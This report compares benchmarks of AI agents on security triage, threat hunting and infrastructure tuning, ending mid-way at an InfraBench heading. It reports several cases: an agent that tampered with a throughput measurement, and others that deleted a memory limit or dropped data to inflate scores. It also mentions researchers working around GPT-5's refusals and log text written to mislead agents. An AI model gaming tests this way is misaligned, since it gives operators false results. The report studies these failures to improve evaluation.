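A security investigation usually starts with triage, which means deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 network alerts, of which 55 were real and 80 were false. GPT-5 dismissed all 80 false alerts and recognised 52 of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 real alerts but wrongly flagged 7 false ones, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 34.

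Real attacks made up 41% of these alerts, far more than a security team would normally see. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a working security centre where 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would include ten real ones. With the error rates from the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would recognise nearly all ten but also flag about 8,700 false alerts as attacks. GPT-5 flagged none of the 80 false alerts in the test, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 3.7%, or 3,700 false alarms per 100,000 alerts.

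If the alert looks real, the investigator builds a timeline from several kinds of record. In one *APTInvestBench* case, based on a 2019 attack by the hacking group APT27, an agent began with a suspicious request to a web server. It found a later request from the same address for an unusual page, and the server's records showed that the web server program had created that page's file. The agent then traced which programs had started which others until it found one that had connected to an outside machine. It matched this connection to an encrypted session in the network records and dismissed a similar session nearby as a routine certificate check.

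Reconstructing an attack requires more than one record. For example, one record may identify a file's creator only by a number, and a second is needed to match that number to a program. About 70% of the attack actions in *APTInvestBench* require at least two records to establish.

The timeline should show how the intruder got in and what they did next. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on triage and three of these later questions, using 51 scenarios. They simulated some of the attacks and took others from a public collection of logs. The models had no tools and received the relevant logs in pieces, so the benchmark tests reading evidence rather than finding it. The results below are totals for two of the larger models, on logs condensed into one line per action.

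| Task | GPT-5: attacks found | GPT-5: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks found | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether there was an attack | 10 of 10 | 15 | 10 of 10 | 134 |
| Find how the intruder kept access | 5 of 9 | 3 | 8 of 9 | 42 |
| Find moves to other machines | 2 of 24 | 3 | 11 of 24 | 45 |
| Find data the intruder took out | 7 of 7 | 3 | 7 of 7 | 37 |

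Gemini's perfect score in the top row means little because it also flagged 134 of the 166 harmless pieces of log. Both models found all the stolen data but missed most of the attacker's moves to other machines, a serious weakness because the attack can continue there.

GPT-5 mini's score for finding stolen data rose from 0.12 to 0.62 after Anand and colleagues added security guidance to the prompts, describing attackers' habits and common false alarms. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. They had studied errors on some of the test scenarios before rewriting the prompts, so part of the gain may not carry over to new cases. Still, an agent with instructions written only for outages would presumably lack this guidance.

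Finally, the investigator decides what the intruder compromised. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. The agent receives an alert with little more than a time and one employee's email address, and must list the internet addresses, websites and email accounts involved. Five agent designs using GPT-5.5 found 82% to 88% of them, but 28% to 39% of the items they listed had nothing to do with the attack. A company that blocked everything on such a list would also cut off innocent people and services.

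The designs ranged from a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls to a coordinator with six specialists. In smaller trials with four other models, the team of specialists listed more of the attack's traces than the plain agent, but with three of those models it also listed a larger share of innocent items. All five designs did better than a fixed sequence of queries written by experts, whereas in SRE-Marathon fixed rules beat nearly every agent.

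### Answering set questions

Much of the encouraging evidence about security agents comes from tests in which the examiner already knows the attack. Jajodia and colleagues built 25 cases of this kind, with 229 questions, from exercises that train junior analysts. The agent receives files such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and answers one question at a time using command-line tools.

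Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 11 models, answered an average of 82% of the questions in each case correctly, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 81% and completed 5. If the questions were independent, an agent with an 82% chance on each of nine would answer them all correctly only 17% of the time. In practice they depend on each other, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious file can't answer later questions about its contents. This was the most common reason for failure among the better models.

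Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71% and GPT-5 scored 67% on questions about how the intruder first got in. They did better at recognising the intruder's early probing of the network, scoring 100% and 90%. Probing leaves a simple pattern, such as one machine trying many ports on another, while the first break-in may be hidden in a document or an ordinary-looking email.

Public solutions to the exercises exist, so models may have seen the answers in training. To check for this, the researchers gave GPT-5 four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. This is reassuring, although three of the four exercises were easy. GPT-5 also refused some of the original tasks as violations of its usage policy, and the researchers had to work around its safeguards to finish the test. A company that switches its incident agent to security work could meet the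 same refusals during an intrusion.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* uses set questions on a larger scale. It has 57 tables of logs from Microsoft's security services, collected in a controlled cloud account, and 7,542 questions generated from graphs of the investigations. To answer, the agent has to query the tables and follow several links between records. This is closer to real work than the multiple-choice questions in some security tests, which *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises for not requiring a model to extract evidence from raw records.

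But a question can give away part of the answer. An agent asked which address scanned the network can infer that a scan took place. Jajodia and colleagues therefore rewrote their questions to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan. When one original question asked which PHP file (a kind of web page) an attacker had visited, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for PHP files and found it. It missed the file when the question mentioned only "a file", because it searched for other types. In another case, the neutral wording helped GPT-4o-mini, which looked for the pattern of a scan instead of just naming an address with a lot of traffic.

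Even the rewritten questions specify what sort of thing the agent should look for and in what order. The researchers say this suits the work of a junior analyst but doesn't capture an expert's open-ended exploration.

### Hunting for an attack nobody has reported

Threat hunting means searching for intruders when no alert has revealed them. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested five models on this task by placing recordings of real attack procedures in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. They shifted the times and disguised the names so that the models could not recognise the recordings. Each model had to write its own database queries and flag the exact time of each malicious event.

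Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. No model found every event in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every tactic (an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it for none. A later revision of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) says models "fail badly" at this kind of hunting.

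Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes what appears to be a larger round of the same test by Simbian, a security company. It covered 11 models and more than 880 runs, and again no model passed. A search found no individual scores for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

The 3.8% figure probably understates how well the models would do in practice. One malicious program can produce hundreds of log entries, and an investigator who finds the program has learned most of what matters without flagging each entry. Claude Opus 4.6 found half of the events for five tactics, and its overall score may still be so low because those tactics produced few events.

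Another problem is that the answer key came from Sigma rules, a public format for describing suspicious log entries, so software that ran the same rules might score very well without any reasoning. Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, since the agent has to guess which events those rules would count. Failing is still informative, because the pass mark requires only half the events for each tactic.

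### Why hunting is harder

Agents might do worse at threat hunting because they reason badly, face too much data, or lack hints. A useful first step is to compare how much help each benchmark gives them at the start.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | Set questions about a known attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answered 82% of questions |
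| *LEGION* | An alert naming one account | GPT-5.5 | Retrieved 89–97% of attack events |
| *APTInvestBench* | Three leads, only one from the attack | Average of 11 models | Retrieved enough evidence for 44% of attack actions |
| *Cyber Defense Benchmark* | No lead | Claude Opus 4.6 | Flagged 3.8% of malicious events |

Agents scored well when given set questions or an alert naming an account, and much worse when given unreliable leads or none. This suggests that hints matter, but the tests also differ in their models, logs and scoring. *LEGION* counts an attack event as retrieved if any query returns it, even if the agent never recognises it as malicious, whereas the hunting test requires the agent to flag it.

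The amount of data doesn't explain much of the gap. The *LEGION* results come from databases of about 600,000 and more than two million events, both larger than those in the hunting test. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events in the smaller database, one agent's reports still included 92% of the expected findings, and the share of items on its list that belonged to the attack fell only from 69% to 65%. Tripling the innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as employees signing in while travelling, had even less effect.

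Purpose-built tools don't explain the difference either. When the researchers took away the same agent's tools for detecting suspicious users and programs, and left it with only database queries and a service for looking up known threats, its report still contained 89% of the expected findings. An agent with general access can apparently investigate quite well once it has a starting point.

Tests that keep the cases the same give better evidence for the value of guidance. Jajodia and colleagues removed structure from the task by giving GPT-5 all the questions about a case at once instead of one at a time. The files and questions stayed the same, but its scores fell by 11 to 15 points, depending on the type of evidence. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also finds that guiding models through a standard sequence of steps works better than letting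 them reason freely.

Reasoning is part of the problem too. Across the 11 models in *APTInvestBench*, agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. More hints about where to look wouldn't close this gap of about 19 percentage points, because the agents had already retrieved the evidence.

Some of Simbian's results also suggest that hints are not the whole explanation, since Black Hat MEA says the agents received a briefing on the threat and still failed. However, a general briefing may be much less useful than an alert that names an account. The most likely explanation is that agents depend heavily on a specific starting point, and that their reasoning limits them after that. Researchers could test this by giving one agent the same logs three times, once with an alert, once with a vague briefing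 and once with neither.

An outage normally comes with an alert or a complaint, so an incident agent has had little reason to learn to search without one. If it takes on security work, it therefore has a better chance with security alerts than with threat hunting, which starts without an alert.

### Slack's director, experts and critic

Slack's security investigation system began in May 2025 as a 300-word prompt given to an ordinary coding agent. The prototype was sometimes impressive at cross-checking evidence from different sources, but at other times it jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its assumptions helped only a little.

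The team then divided the work into separate calls to a model, each with one purpose and a fixed answer format. A Director agent plans the investigation and asks questions. Four experts answer them, covering sign-ins and permissions, cloud systems, source code, and known threats. A Critic gives each finding a credibility score, and only the most credible findings go into the timeline that the Director uses to choose the next question.

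The Director begins an investigation by sending a question to all four experts, so that they check every data source. Once it is clear which experts have found something relevant, the Director questions those experts individually, and it ends the investigation when it has enough for a report. Slack uses cheap models for the experts, which read the most data, and an expensive one for the Director, which receives only the condensed timeline.

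The agent still asks a question, gathers evidence, checks it and decides what to ask next. The parts specific to security are mainly the data sources, the experts' knowledge and the Critic's standards for good evidence. A company could keep the same arrangement for outages and replace the experts, but it would be adapting the agent to the new job, not transferring it unchanged.

In an example Slack published, a suspicious sequence of commands triggered an alert but turned out to be legitimate monitoring. While checking this, the Critic noticed that an earlier program in the same chain had exposed a password or similar secret, which the expert had judged to be handled safely. The Director changed course to investigate the exposure, and Slack's security staff passed the problem to the team responsible.

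Slack says such unprompted discoveries happen often and that its staff now supervise investigations instead of gathering the evidence themselves. It does not report how often the agents reach the right conclusion, how many attacks they miss or how much time they save. It also doesn't compare them with the prototype on the same alerts. The example is good evidence that a critic can catch an expert's mistake, but we can't tell from one selected success how many mistakes both miss.

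### Records an opponent can change

Unlike a faulty release, an intruder with enough access can delete or alter records of the attack. Most tests leave this out. Jajodia and colleagues assume the evidence is intact and available, and Anand and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade a language model.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang and colleagues prepared up to seven versions of the logs for each of 56 attacks, including one with only the records from the machines and another with only network traffic. In a version inspired by attackers' methods, they removed every combination of records that could prove a chosen action. In a comparison version, they removed the same number of innocent records instead, which helps separate the effect of losing crucial evidence from that of having fewer logs.

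Agents should claim only what the remaining records can support, but they also lost track of actions that those records could still prove. When the researchers removed everything except the machines' own records, the share of provable actions that reports supported fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions that agents had supported with the full logs lost that support, even though enough evidence remained. Agents made up for most of these losses by supporting other actions.

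Some of this may be ordinary variation, because each version of the logs required a separate run. A company that looked only at the overall score would think the agent had coped well with the missing logs, and would not see that the agent's account of the attack had changed considerably.

An intruder can also leave the records alone and behave like an employee. *LEGION* includes an employee who downloads a large number of files before resigning, using their own account and permissions. Agents reported between 52% and 72% of the expected findings in this case. They did even worse on a fraud in which an attacker sends plausible emails over several weeks to divert payments, where the lowest score was 38%. In both cases, each event looks normal by itself, so the agent has to notice that the overall pattern is unusual for that person.

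Agents' reliance on names gives an opponent another advantage. Of the 19 false alarms raised by at least four of the five models in Anand and colleagues' study, 18 relied heavily on suspicious-sounding names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". An intruder can choose an innocuous name, as with the program disguised as backup software in the earlier example. An attacker can also write text into logs to mislead an agent, so the harness should treat everything in them as evidence and never as instructions.

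### Checking an answer without ground truth

After an outage, an engineer can undo the suspected change and see whether the service recovers, though a recovery can mislead. Security investigators have no equivalent test. If a company changes a stolen password and sees no more strange sign-ins, the intruder may have left or may be using another account that nobody has noticed. If an investigator wrongly concludes that nothing happened, contrary evidence may never appear. An agent that keeps notes on past cases could then store the mistake as a lesson.

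Past intrusions are a poor guide to an agent's reliability because most companies have few confirmed ones. If a company has five, an agent that catches only 55% of intrusions would still identify all five about one time in 20. Confirmed intrusions are also only the ones somebody discovered, so they leave out the attacks most likely to fool the agent.

A company can create its own ground truth by asking staff to harmlessly imitate an attack and checking whether the agent finds it. This is the best direct test, and it can use the company's real logs, but it measures performance only on attacks that the staff thought of. The company would also need to count false alarms by running the agent on periods with no known attacks, and it can't be completely sure that none occurred.

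*APTInvestBench* accepts an action only if the cited records establish it, and a human reviewer can apply the same standard without knowing the full answer. Checking citations this way would expose a claim that the agent guessed, but it would not reveal a compromised machine that the report never mentioned.

Independent investigations can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one agent finds 12 compromised machines, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second agent found two-thirds of the first agent's machines. If it found two-thirds of all compromised machines, the total would be:

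estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15

Together, the agents found 14 different machines, and the estimated total of 15 suggests that they missed about one. The estimate is reliable only if the agents search independently and list only compromised machines. Two agents using the same model will probably make similar mistakes, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. If an intruder has erased the records on five more machines, neither agent can find them, and the estimate will still be 15.

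Using different models may help more with false alarms than with missed attacks. In Anand and colleagues' test, 350 separate false alarms came from only one or two of the five models, while 19 came from four or more. Requiring several models to agree would therefore remove many false alarms. But it would also discard any real attack that only one model recognised, which may be the most important finding in a security investigation.

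## Infrastructure optimisation: searching for a better state instead of a cause

A company that moves its software to smaller servers can see the saving on its next bill and measure whether customers are waiting longer. This makes optimisation easier to check than a security investigation. But much of the work is a search through possible settings, which ordinary programs can also do, sometimes better than agents.

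### The cheapest server that still works

The task is to choose a configuration *x* that minimises cost, C(*x*), while the response time L(*x*) and the failure rate F(*x*) stay within limits:

minimise C(*x*), subject to L(*x*) ≤ the response-time limit and F(*x*) ≤ the failure limit

In an invented example, a shop needs a server for its payment service and wants every response within half a second. The service receives 400 requests a second on average and 1,000 at its evening peak. It runs without failures on any size of server.

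| Server | Monthly cost | Requests it can process per second | Response time at average load | Response time after a minute of peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $200 | 900 | 0.10 s | 6.8 s |
| Medium | $350 | 1,500 | 0.08 s | 0.15 s |
| Large | $600 | 3,000 | 0.05 s | 0.06 s |

All three servers pass a test at average load, so an agent that ran only this test would choose the small one. At the peak, 100 more requests arrive each second than the small server can process. After a minute, 6,000 are waiting, and a new request takes nearly seven seconds. The agent has to test at peak load to find that the medium server is the right choice.

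Many tuning programs replace the response-time limit with a penalty. *Improving LLM Performance Through Black-Box Online Tuning* (2026) describes SLO-Tuner, which adjusts the settings of a server that runs a language model. It scores each configuration like this:

score = requests served in time per second − 5 × (p99 response time − limit, if positive) − hardware cost

The p99 response time is the time within which 99% of requests finish. SLO-Tuner leaves failed requests out of this figure, so a configuration can avoid the penalty by dropping its slowest requests. It loses no credit by doing so, because a request that misses the limit already earns nothing in the first term. A separate limit on failures would prevent this.

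### When a cost problem has a cause

An agent can treat a cost problem as an incident, as in the fall in cache use at Microsoft mentioned earlier. Companies that run language models can store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text. Cache use had fallen in Azure SRE Agent itself, and its team asked the agent to investigate the alert.

sanchitmehta reports that the agent started two further agents to examine separate hypotheses: that the alert was badly defined, and that caching had really got worse. Both were partly right. Requests to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, never used the cache, but they averaged about 180 tokens and Anthropic caches Haiku prompts only from 4,096 tokens upwards. These requests could never have benefited, so they were a false alarm.

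The real fall, from about 70% to 48%, was in requests to Claude Opus, a larger model, and it increased the share that needed fresh computation by almost three-quarters. Telemetry showed the fall but not its cause. The agent compared the timing with the release history, read the code changes, and found that the rearranged prompts no longer shared an opening. It submitted one fix to restore the shared opening and another to exclude the short requests from the alert.

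The shared pattern of reasoning fits this case well because caching had worked better a week earlier, so there was a change to find. An agent that stopped after explaining the Haiku requests would have missed it. sanchitmehta doesn't give the rate after the repair, but the explanation is specific enough for an engineer to check. If the team had instead asked how to raise reuse from 70% to 85%, there might have been no faulty change to find, and the agent would have had to try different prompt layouts and measure them.

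Hypotheses can still help in that kind of search. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Glia, a group of agents that form hypotheses about a cluster of machines, design experiments in a simulator and study the telemetry. Researchers have used it to decide where to send requests, when to run jobs and how many machines to keep on.

### Propose, measure and keep the best

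An agent can also improve a system without explaining why its changes work. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, starts with a program and asks language models to write variations. Automated tests score each variation. A database stores the results and selects earlier programs to give the models in the next round.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that this process found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres. The rule reduces what VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources". A machine that has run out of memory, for example, may have idle processors that no job can use. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. The 0.7% is Google's own figure, but a year in production is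 a much better test than a benchmark. The rule is ordinary, readable code, so Borg doesn't need a language model to apply it.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added that the agent had reduced the extra data written by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%. The agent also suggested ways to cut the storage space software uses by nearly 9%. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

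In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach, which they call AI-driven research for systems (ADRS), on ten research problems. They used three open-source search programs and two models. Each search ran for up to 100 rounds and usually cost less than $30, and they repeated it three times. The table shows some of the best results.

| Problem | Baseline | Reported result |
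|---|---|---|
| Spread an AI model's work across processors | An AI company's unpublished program | Equally even, 13 times faster to compute |
| Place several AI models on shared processors | Published method | 20.9% cheaper |
| Finish jobs on time using cheap servers that may disappear | Published method | About 6% cheaper on average |
| The same, with servers in several regions | The researchers' extension of that method | 17% cheaper |
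| Order database transactions, knowing all of them in advance | Published method for an online version | About 60% better |
| Move data between clouds | Published method | No improvement |

The results in the table come from the best combinations of search program and model. On the problem of cheap servers in one region, four of the six combinations produced policies that cost more than the published one. Across all ten problems, 38 of the 60 average scores were better than the human design's score.

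The choice of baseline also makes some gains look larger. The 60% gain in ordering transactions came from comparing a program that could see every transaction in advance with a method designed to work without that knowledge. On the original online problem, the search only matched the published method, which the model had probably seen in training. The load-spreading program was about 460 times faster than the open-source version, which took 693 milliseconds, but only 13 times faster than an unpublished program that took 19.5 milliseconds. The 13-fold speedup is the better measure of progress because it uses the faster baseline.

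The load-spreading result also shows how a search can find something useful by trial and error. The task is to divide parts of an AI model among processors so that none has too much work. The open-source program took the parts in order of size and repeatedly looked for the least busy processor. The new program deals them out in a zigzag, which lets the computer work out every position at once. With two processors and parts of sizes 8, 7, 2 and 1, it gives 8 to the first processor, 7 and then 2 to the second, and 1 to the first, so each has 9. When the zigzag first appeared in the search, it brought no gain and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only after later versions used it at several stages.

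Newer search programs have improved on some of these scores. *FrugalEvo* (2026), which uses a strong model to explore strategies and a cheaper one to refine them, reports a score of 4,405 on transaction ordering, compared with 2,725 for the published method and 4,239 for the best average in the study by Cheng and colleagues. It also reports 0.147 on load spreading, compared with 0.127 for the human design, though that score depends partly on hardware speed.

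*AdaEvolve* (2026) is more relevant to whether agents generalise. Its search program used the same settings on 185 problems in geometry, computer systems and algorithm design. It did better than other open-source search programs on all of them, and matched or beat human designs on six of seven systems problems. The search procedure carried over between very different subjects, but each problem came with an automatic test, which had to capture what mattered in that subject.

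Cheng and colleagues say the approach suits problems where the change is small and self-contained, a test can reliably rank the candidates, and each test uses few resources. Scheduling often meets these conditions because researchers can use a simulator. A company that wants to reduce the computing resources used by a live payment service may not have a simulator, and it can't safely try a hundred configurations on its customers.

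### Agents against ordinary search

*InferenceBench* (2026) tests whether agents do this work better than a simple search program. An agent gets one graphics processor and two hours to set up a server for a language model and make it as fast as possible. Four versions of the task measure the delay before an answer begins, how fast it is written, the number of simultaneous requests completed, and a mixture of these. The server must keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on a set of questions.

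The researchers ran 15 combinations of model and harness, three times on each version. They compared the results with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on its default settings. They also ran three ordinary searches over vLLM's settings for two hours each. One chose settings at random. The other two, SMAC and TPE, used earlier results to decide what to try next. The table shows speed relative to a simple, slow server.

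| Method | Overall | Many simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 11.5× | 46.7× |
| TPE | 11.3× | 43.5× |
| Random search | 10.2× | 41.8× |
| Best agent (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.1× | 33.9× |
| vLLM, default settings | 4.1× | 48.7× |
| Median agent | 3.9× | 19.3× |

Even random search beat the best agent overall. With many simultaneous requests, every agent did worse on average than unmodified vLLM. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because they had to build a working server from scratch and a failed run counted as no improvement, while the researchers told the search programs which settings to vary. Newer models may do better.

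Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the agent mentioned quantization, a standard way to speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely, in 96% of runs. But the median run tried only one non-default configuration. Agents also lost good configurations they had found. If each run is scored by its best working server at any point, the best results on the four versions average 12.3×, compared with 8.6× for the servers that agents delivered.

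Clearer instructions fixed part of this. The researchers told two agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. Claude Opus 4.7's overall score rose from 2.3× to 8.6×, and its valid runs from 5 to 11 out of 12. GPT-5.4 improved only from 5.1× to 5.5×. More time didn't help in a separate test of three Claude models, and the two stronger ones did slightly worse with eight hours than with two.

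In the medical studies, experts and students used the same method but differed in what they knew. Here the agents knew the relevant techniques but didn't test them methodically. This supports the builders' view that general skill at forming and checking hypotheses matters, but it also shows that agents can't be relied on to have that skill. For this kind of tuning, a company may do better to have an agent set up the server and an ordinary program search for better settings.

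An agent's own running costs also reduce any saving it makes. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a benchmark of agents on optimisation problems from five fields, finds that models with similar results can differ greatly in token cost.

### Leaving the calculation to ordinary code

Engineers at Salesforce, a business software company, reached a similar division of labour after their first designs failed. Sharma and Hegde report in *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* that 86% of the company's containers (packaged programs that run on shared machines) were using less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested. About half the capacity Salesforce was paying for sat idle. The team wanted an agent to lower these requests, but some containers, like the payment service in the earlier example, might need the spare capacity at peak times.

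The agent had trouble finding the right number to change. One service could have several processor settings in different files, with a rule for one environment or region overriding the rest. In one case, changing the obvious setting had no effect because an environment-specific setting overrode it. The team kept adding instructions for such cases, but the agent still struggled with files arranged in unfamiliar ways. Dividing the work among several agents didn't help much, because the same inputs could still lead to different plans.

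The team then split the job into three steps:

1. An agent reads the files and works out which settings control each service.
2. An ordinary program calculates the new values.
3. Another agent edits the files and submits the change.

The program in the middle uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices under fixed rules. It has to limit both wasted capacity and complexity. Giving every service its own setting would waste the least capacity but leave engineers with a complicated set of files, while one shared setting would be simple but wasteful. The program always gives the same answer for the same input, which the models hadn't done.

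Salesforce's engineers also stopped relying on agents to review the changes and used automatic builds and tests instead. Sharma and Hegde say reliability "improved dramatically", but they don't report error rates or how much money the changes saved. Their account is better evidence about which part of the work gave the models trouble than about the size of the improvement.

Other software already makes such calculations without a language model. Imberti and Cavagnis (2026), in *Domain-Knowledge Driven Configuration Tuning of Kubernetes Workloads*, compared two methods against settings that engineers had chosen in advance. Rules of thumb produced an answer in less than a second and cut costs by an average of 24%, while a mathematical solver took about 46 seconds and cut them by 33%. The agent in *FinOps Agent* gets its recommendations from a separate optimisation tool.

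If an incident agent helps to cut costs in a system like Salesforce's, some of the saving comes from the solver. The agent finds out which setting is in force, which resembles tracing a fault through a system's configuration, so experience with incidents could help with that step. A fair test of transfer would give every agent the same solver and compare how often each identifies the setting correctly.

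### Gains that exist only on the test

An automatic score lets an agent check thousands of ideas without asking anyone, but it rewards exploiting any flaw in the test. In one *InferenceBench* run, an agent produced a server that appeared to generate 118 million tokens a second because it had interfered with the measurement. The server answered 122 of 500 accuracy questions correctly, just above the 121.6 it needed to pass. The benchmark's checks flagged 11 of 180 runs for breaking the rules.

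Cheng and colleagues saw similar shortcuts. One program cut the cost of moving data between clouds by 90% by leaving some of the data behind. Another deleted the memory limit it was supposed to stay within. Letting the model edit only the relevant part of the code made this less common, because the model could no longer change the limits or the test.

A comparison can be misleading even when nobody has cheated. Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, describes a small program that ran 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft but only 2.03 times faster than the version the search started from. One configuration made a server 17% faster on one machine and 0.5% faster on another of the same model. Two other programs, meant to replace negative numbers with zero, seemed to run 61,000 times faster because they returned their input unchanged. The test didn't catch this because it contained only positive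 numbers. Chen's examples come from a four-day pilot, so they don't show how common such errors are, but the errors are easy to guard against. Chen's system sends any speed-up above tenfold to a person for review.

A program can also pass a fair test and still do badly when conditions change. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 30 programs that AI search had produced for five kinds of systems work. They looked for valid workloads on which each program did worse than the human-written program it replaced, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. The new program was much slower in 25 cases, used much more memory in 11, crashed or gave an invalid result in seven, and produced a worse solution in six.

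One of these programs decides which processor should run each AI model. For each model, the human version scans the processors once, while the AI version scans them again for every processor it considers. With 100 models and 50 processors, that means about 250,000 steps instead of 5,000. A slow answer could leave the company using an old arrangement after demand has changed.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately searched for bad cases, so some of these weaknesses may rarely matter. The human programs probably have bad cases too. When the researchers penalised such weaknesses during the search for programs, the final programs avoided them, but the gains on the original tests shrank. Sometimes the best robust program was close to the human design it was meant to improve.

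## The same agents compared across kinds of task

Most benchmarks of operational work cover one job, and each tests its own set of agents. A few test the same models on several kinds of work. Their results suggest that strong models do well in most areas, but none of these benchmarks measures whether adapting an agent to one job helps it with another.

### Three jobs in ITBench

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 13.8% on 42 reliability scenarios, 25.2% on 50 compliance and security scenarios, and 0% on two cost management scenarios. These figures don't show that agents are best at security or hopeless at managing costs.

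Each job had its own agent, but all three used similar techniques, such as alternating between reasoning and tool calls and reviewing their own work. The reliability and cost agents shared a set of tools for querying logs, metrics and request traces, while the compliance agent had tools for writing and running checks on a system's settings. A difference between two scores could come from the agents, their tools or the difficulty of the tasks.

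The three headline figures also measure different things. The 13.8% is how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the cause of an incident. The 25.2% belongs to the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the 0% is how often any model fixed a cost problem. Four models attempted all three jobs, with these success rates in per cent:

| Model | Outage: cause found | Outage: repaired | Compliance task completed | Cost: cause found | Cost: fixed |
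|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 11.4 | 24.7 | 33 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o found the cause of cost problems more often than the cause of outages, but there were only two cost scenarios, so this could easily be luck. In one, a cost alert gave false alarms because its threshold was too low. In the other, a wrong setting made the system run too many copies of a program. In both, the agent had to find a faulty setting, which is more like incident response than an open-ended search for a cheaper configuration.

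The four models rank in the same order for repairing outages and for compliance, and their scores for finding the causes of cost problems also fit that order. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that some models are better at all of this work. The order is less stable between kinds of compliance task. GPT-4o completed 40% of the easiest kind and GPT-4o mini 16%, but on one kind involving Red Hat's version of Linux, GPT-4o completed 8% and GPT-4o mini 30%.

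The security tasks are compliance checks, and IBM Research's *AI agents have the potential to revolutionize work* calls this part of the benchmark "compliance assessment". In a typical task, the agent receives a rule that limits which programs may share their host machine's network connection. It writes code to collect the relevant settings and test them against the rule. The researchers misconfigured some of the systems at random, and the agent has to detect the wrong settings or confirm that there are none. It doesn't have to trace an intruder or uncover hidden evidence, so a good score wouldn't show that it could investigate a break-in.

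### Later versions of ITBench

When Jha and colleagues published the benchmark at a conference later in 2025, it had 102 scenarios, and the success rates were 11.4% for reliability, 25.2% for compliance and 25.8% for cost. The reliability rate had fallen because it now counted repairs instead of diagnoses. The conference slides for *ITBench* still list 42 reliability and 50 compliance scenarios, which leaves ten for cost. Adding eight cost scenarios was enough to raise the score from 0% to 25.8%, excluding the tasks on spotting unusual spending, which the researchers scored separately. The original 0% came from only two scenarios, so it was very weak evidence of how well agents manage costs.

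Newer models have been tested only on the reliability tasks. *ITBench-AA* (2026), by IBM and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs every model in the same harness on 59 recorded incidents. A diagnosis scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it names that were true causes, so naming the right component and one wrong one scores 50%. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. On a later version of Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56%. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 13.8%, because the tasks, tools and scoring have changed.

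GPT-6 Astra came first on Incident-Arena but ranked below the top three on this benchmark. Incident-Arena requires a lasting repair, while this benchmark requires a precise diagnosis, so a model's rank can depend on which part of an incident the test covers.

Artificial Analysis and IBM plan to add cost and compliance tasks. For now, the public repository for IBM's *ITBench* has separate leaderboards for reliability and compliance, each with its own reference agent. An IBM and UC Berkeley study of failures used 310 recordings of an agent working on reliability problems and none from cost or compliance work. ITBench covers several kinds of operational work, but it hasn't yet shown how current models compare across them.

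### Recovery and deployment in InfraBench

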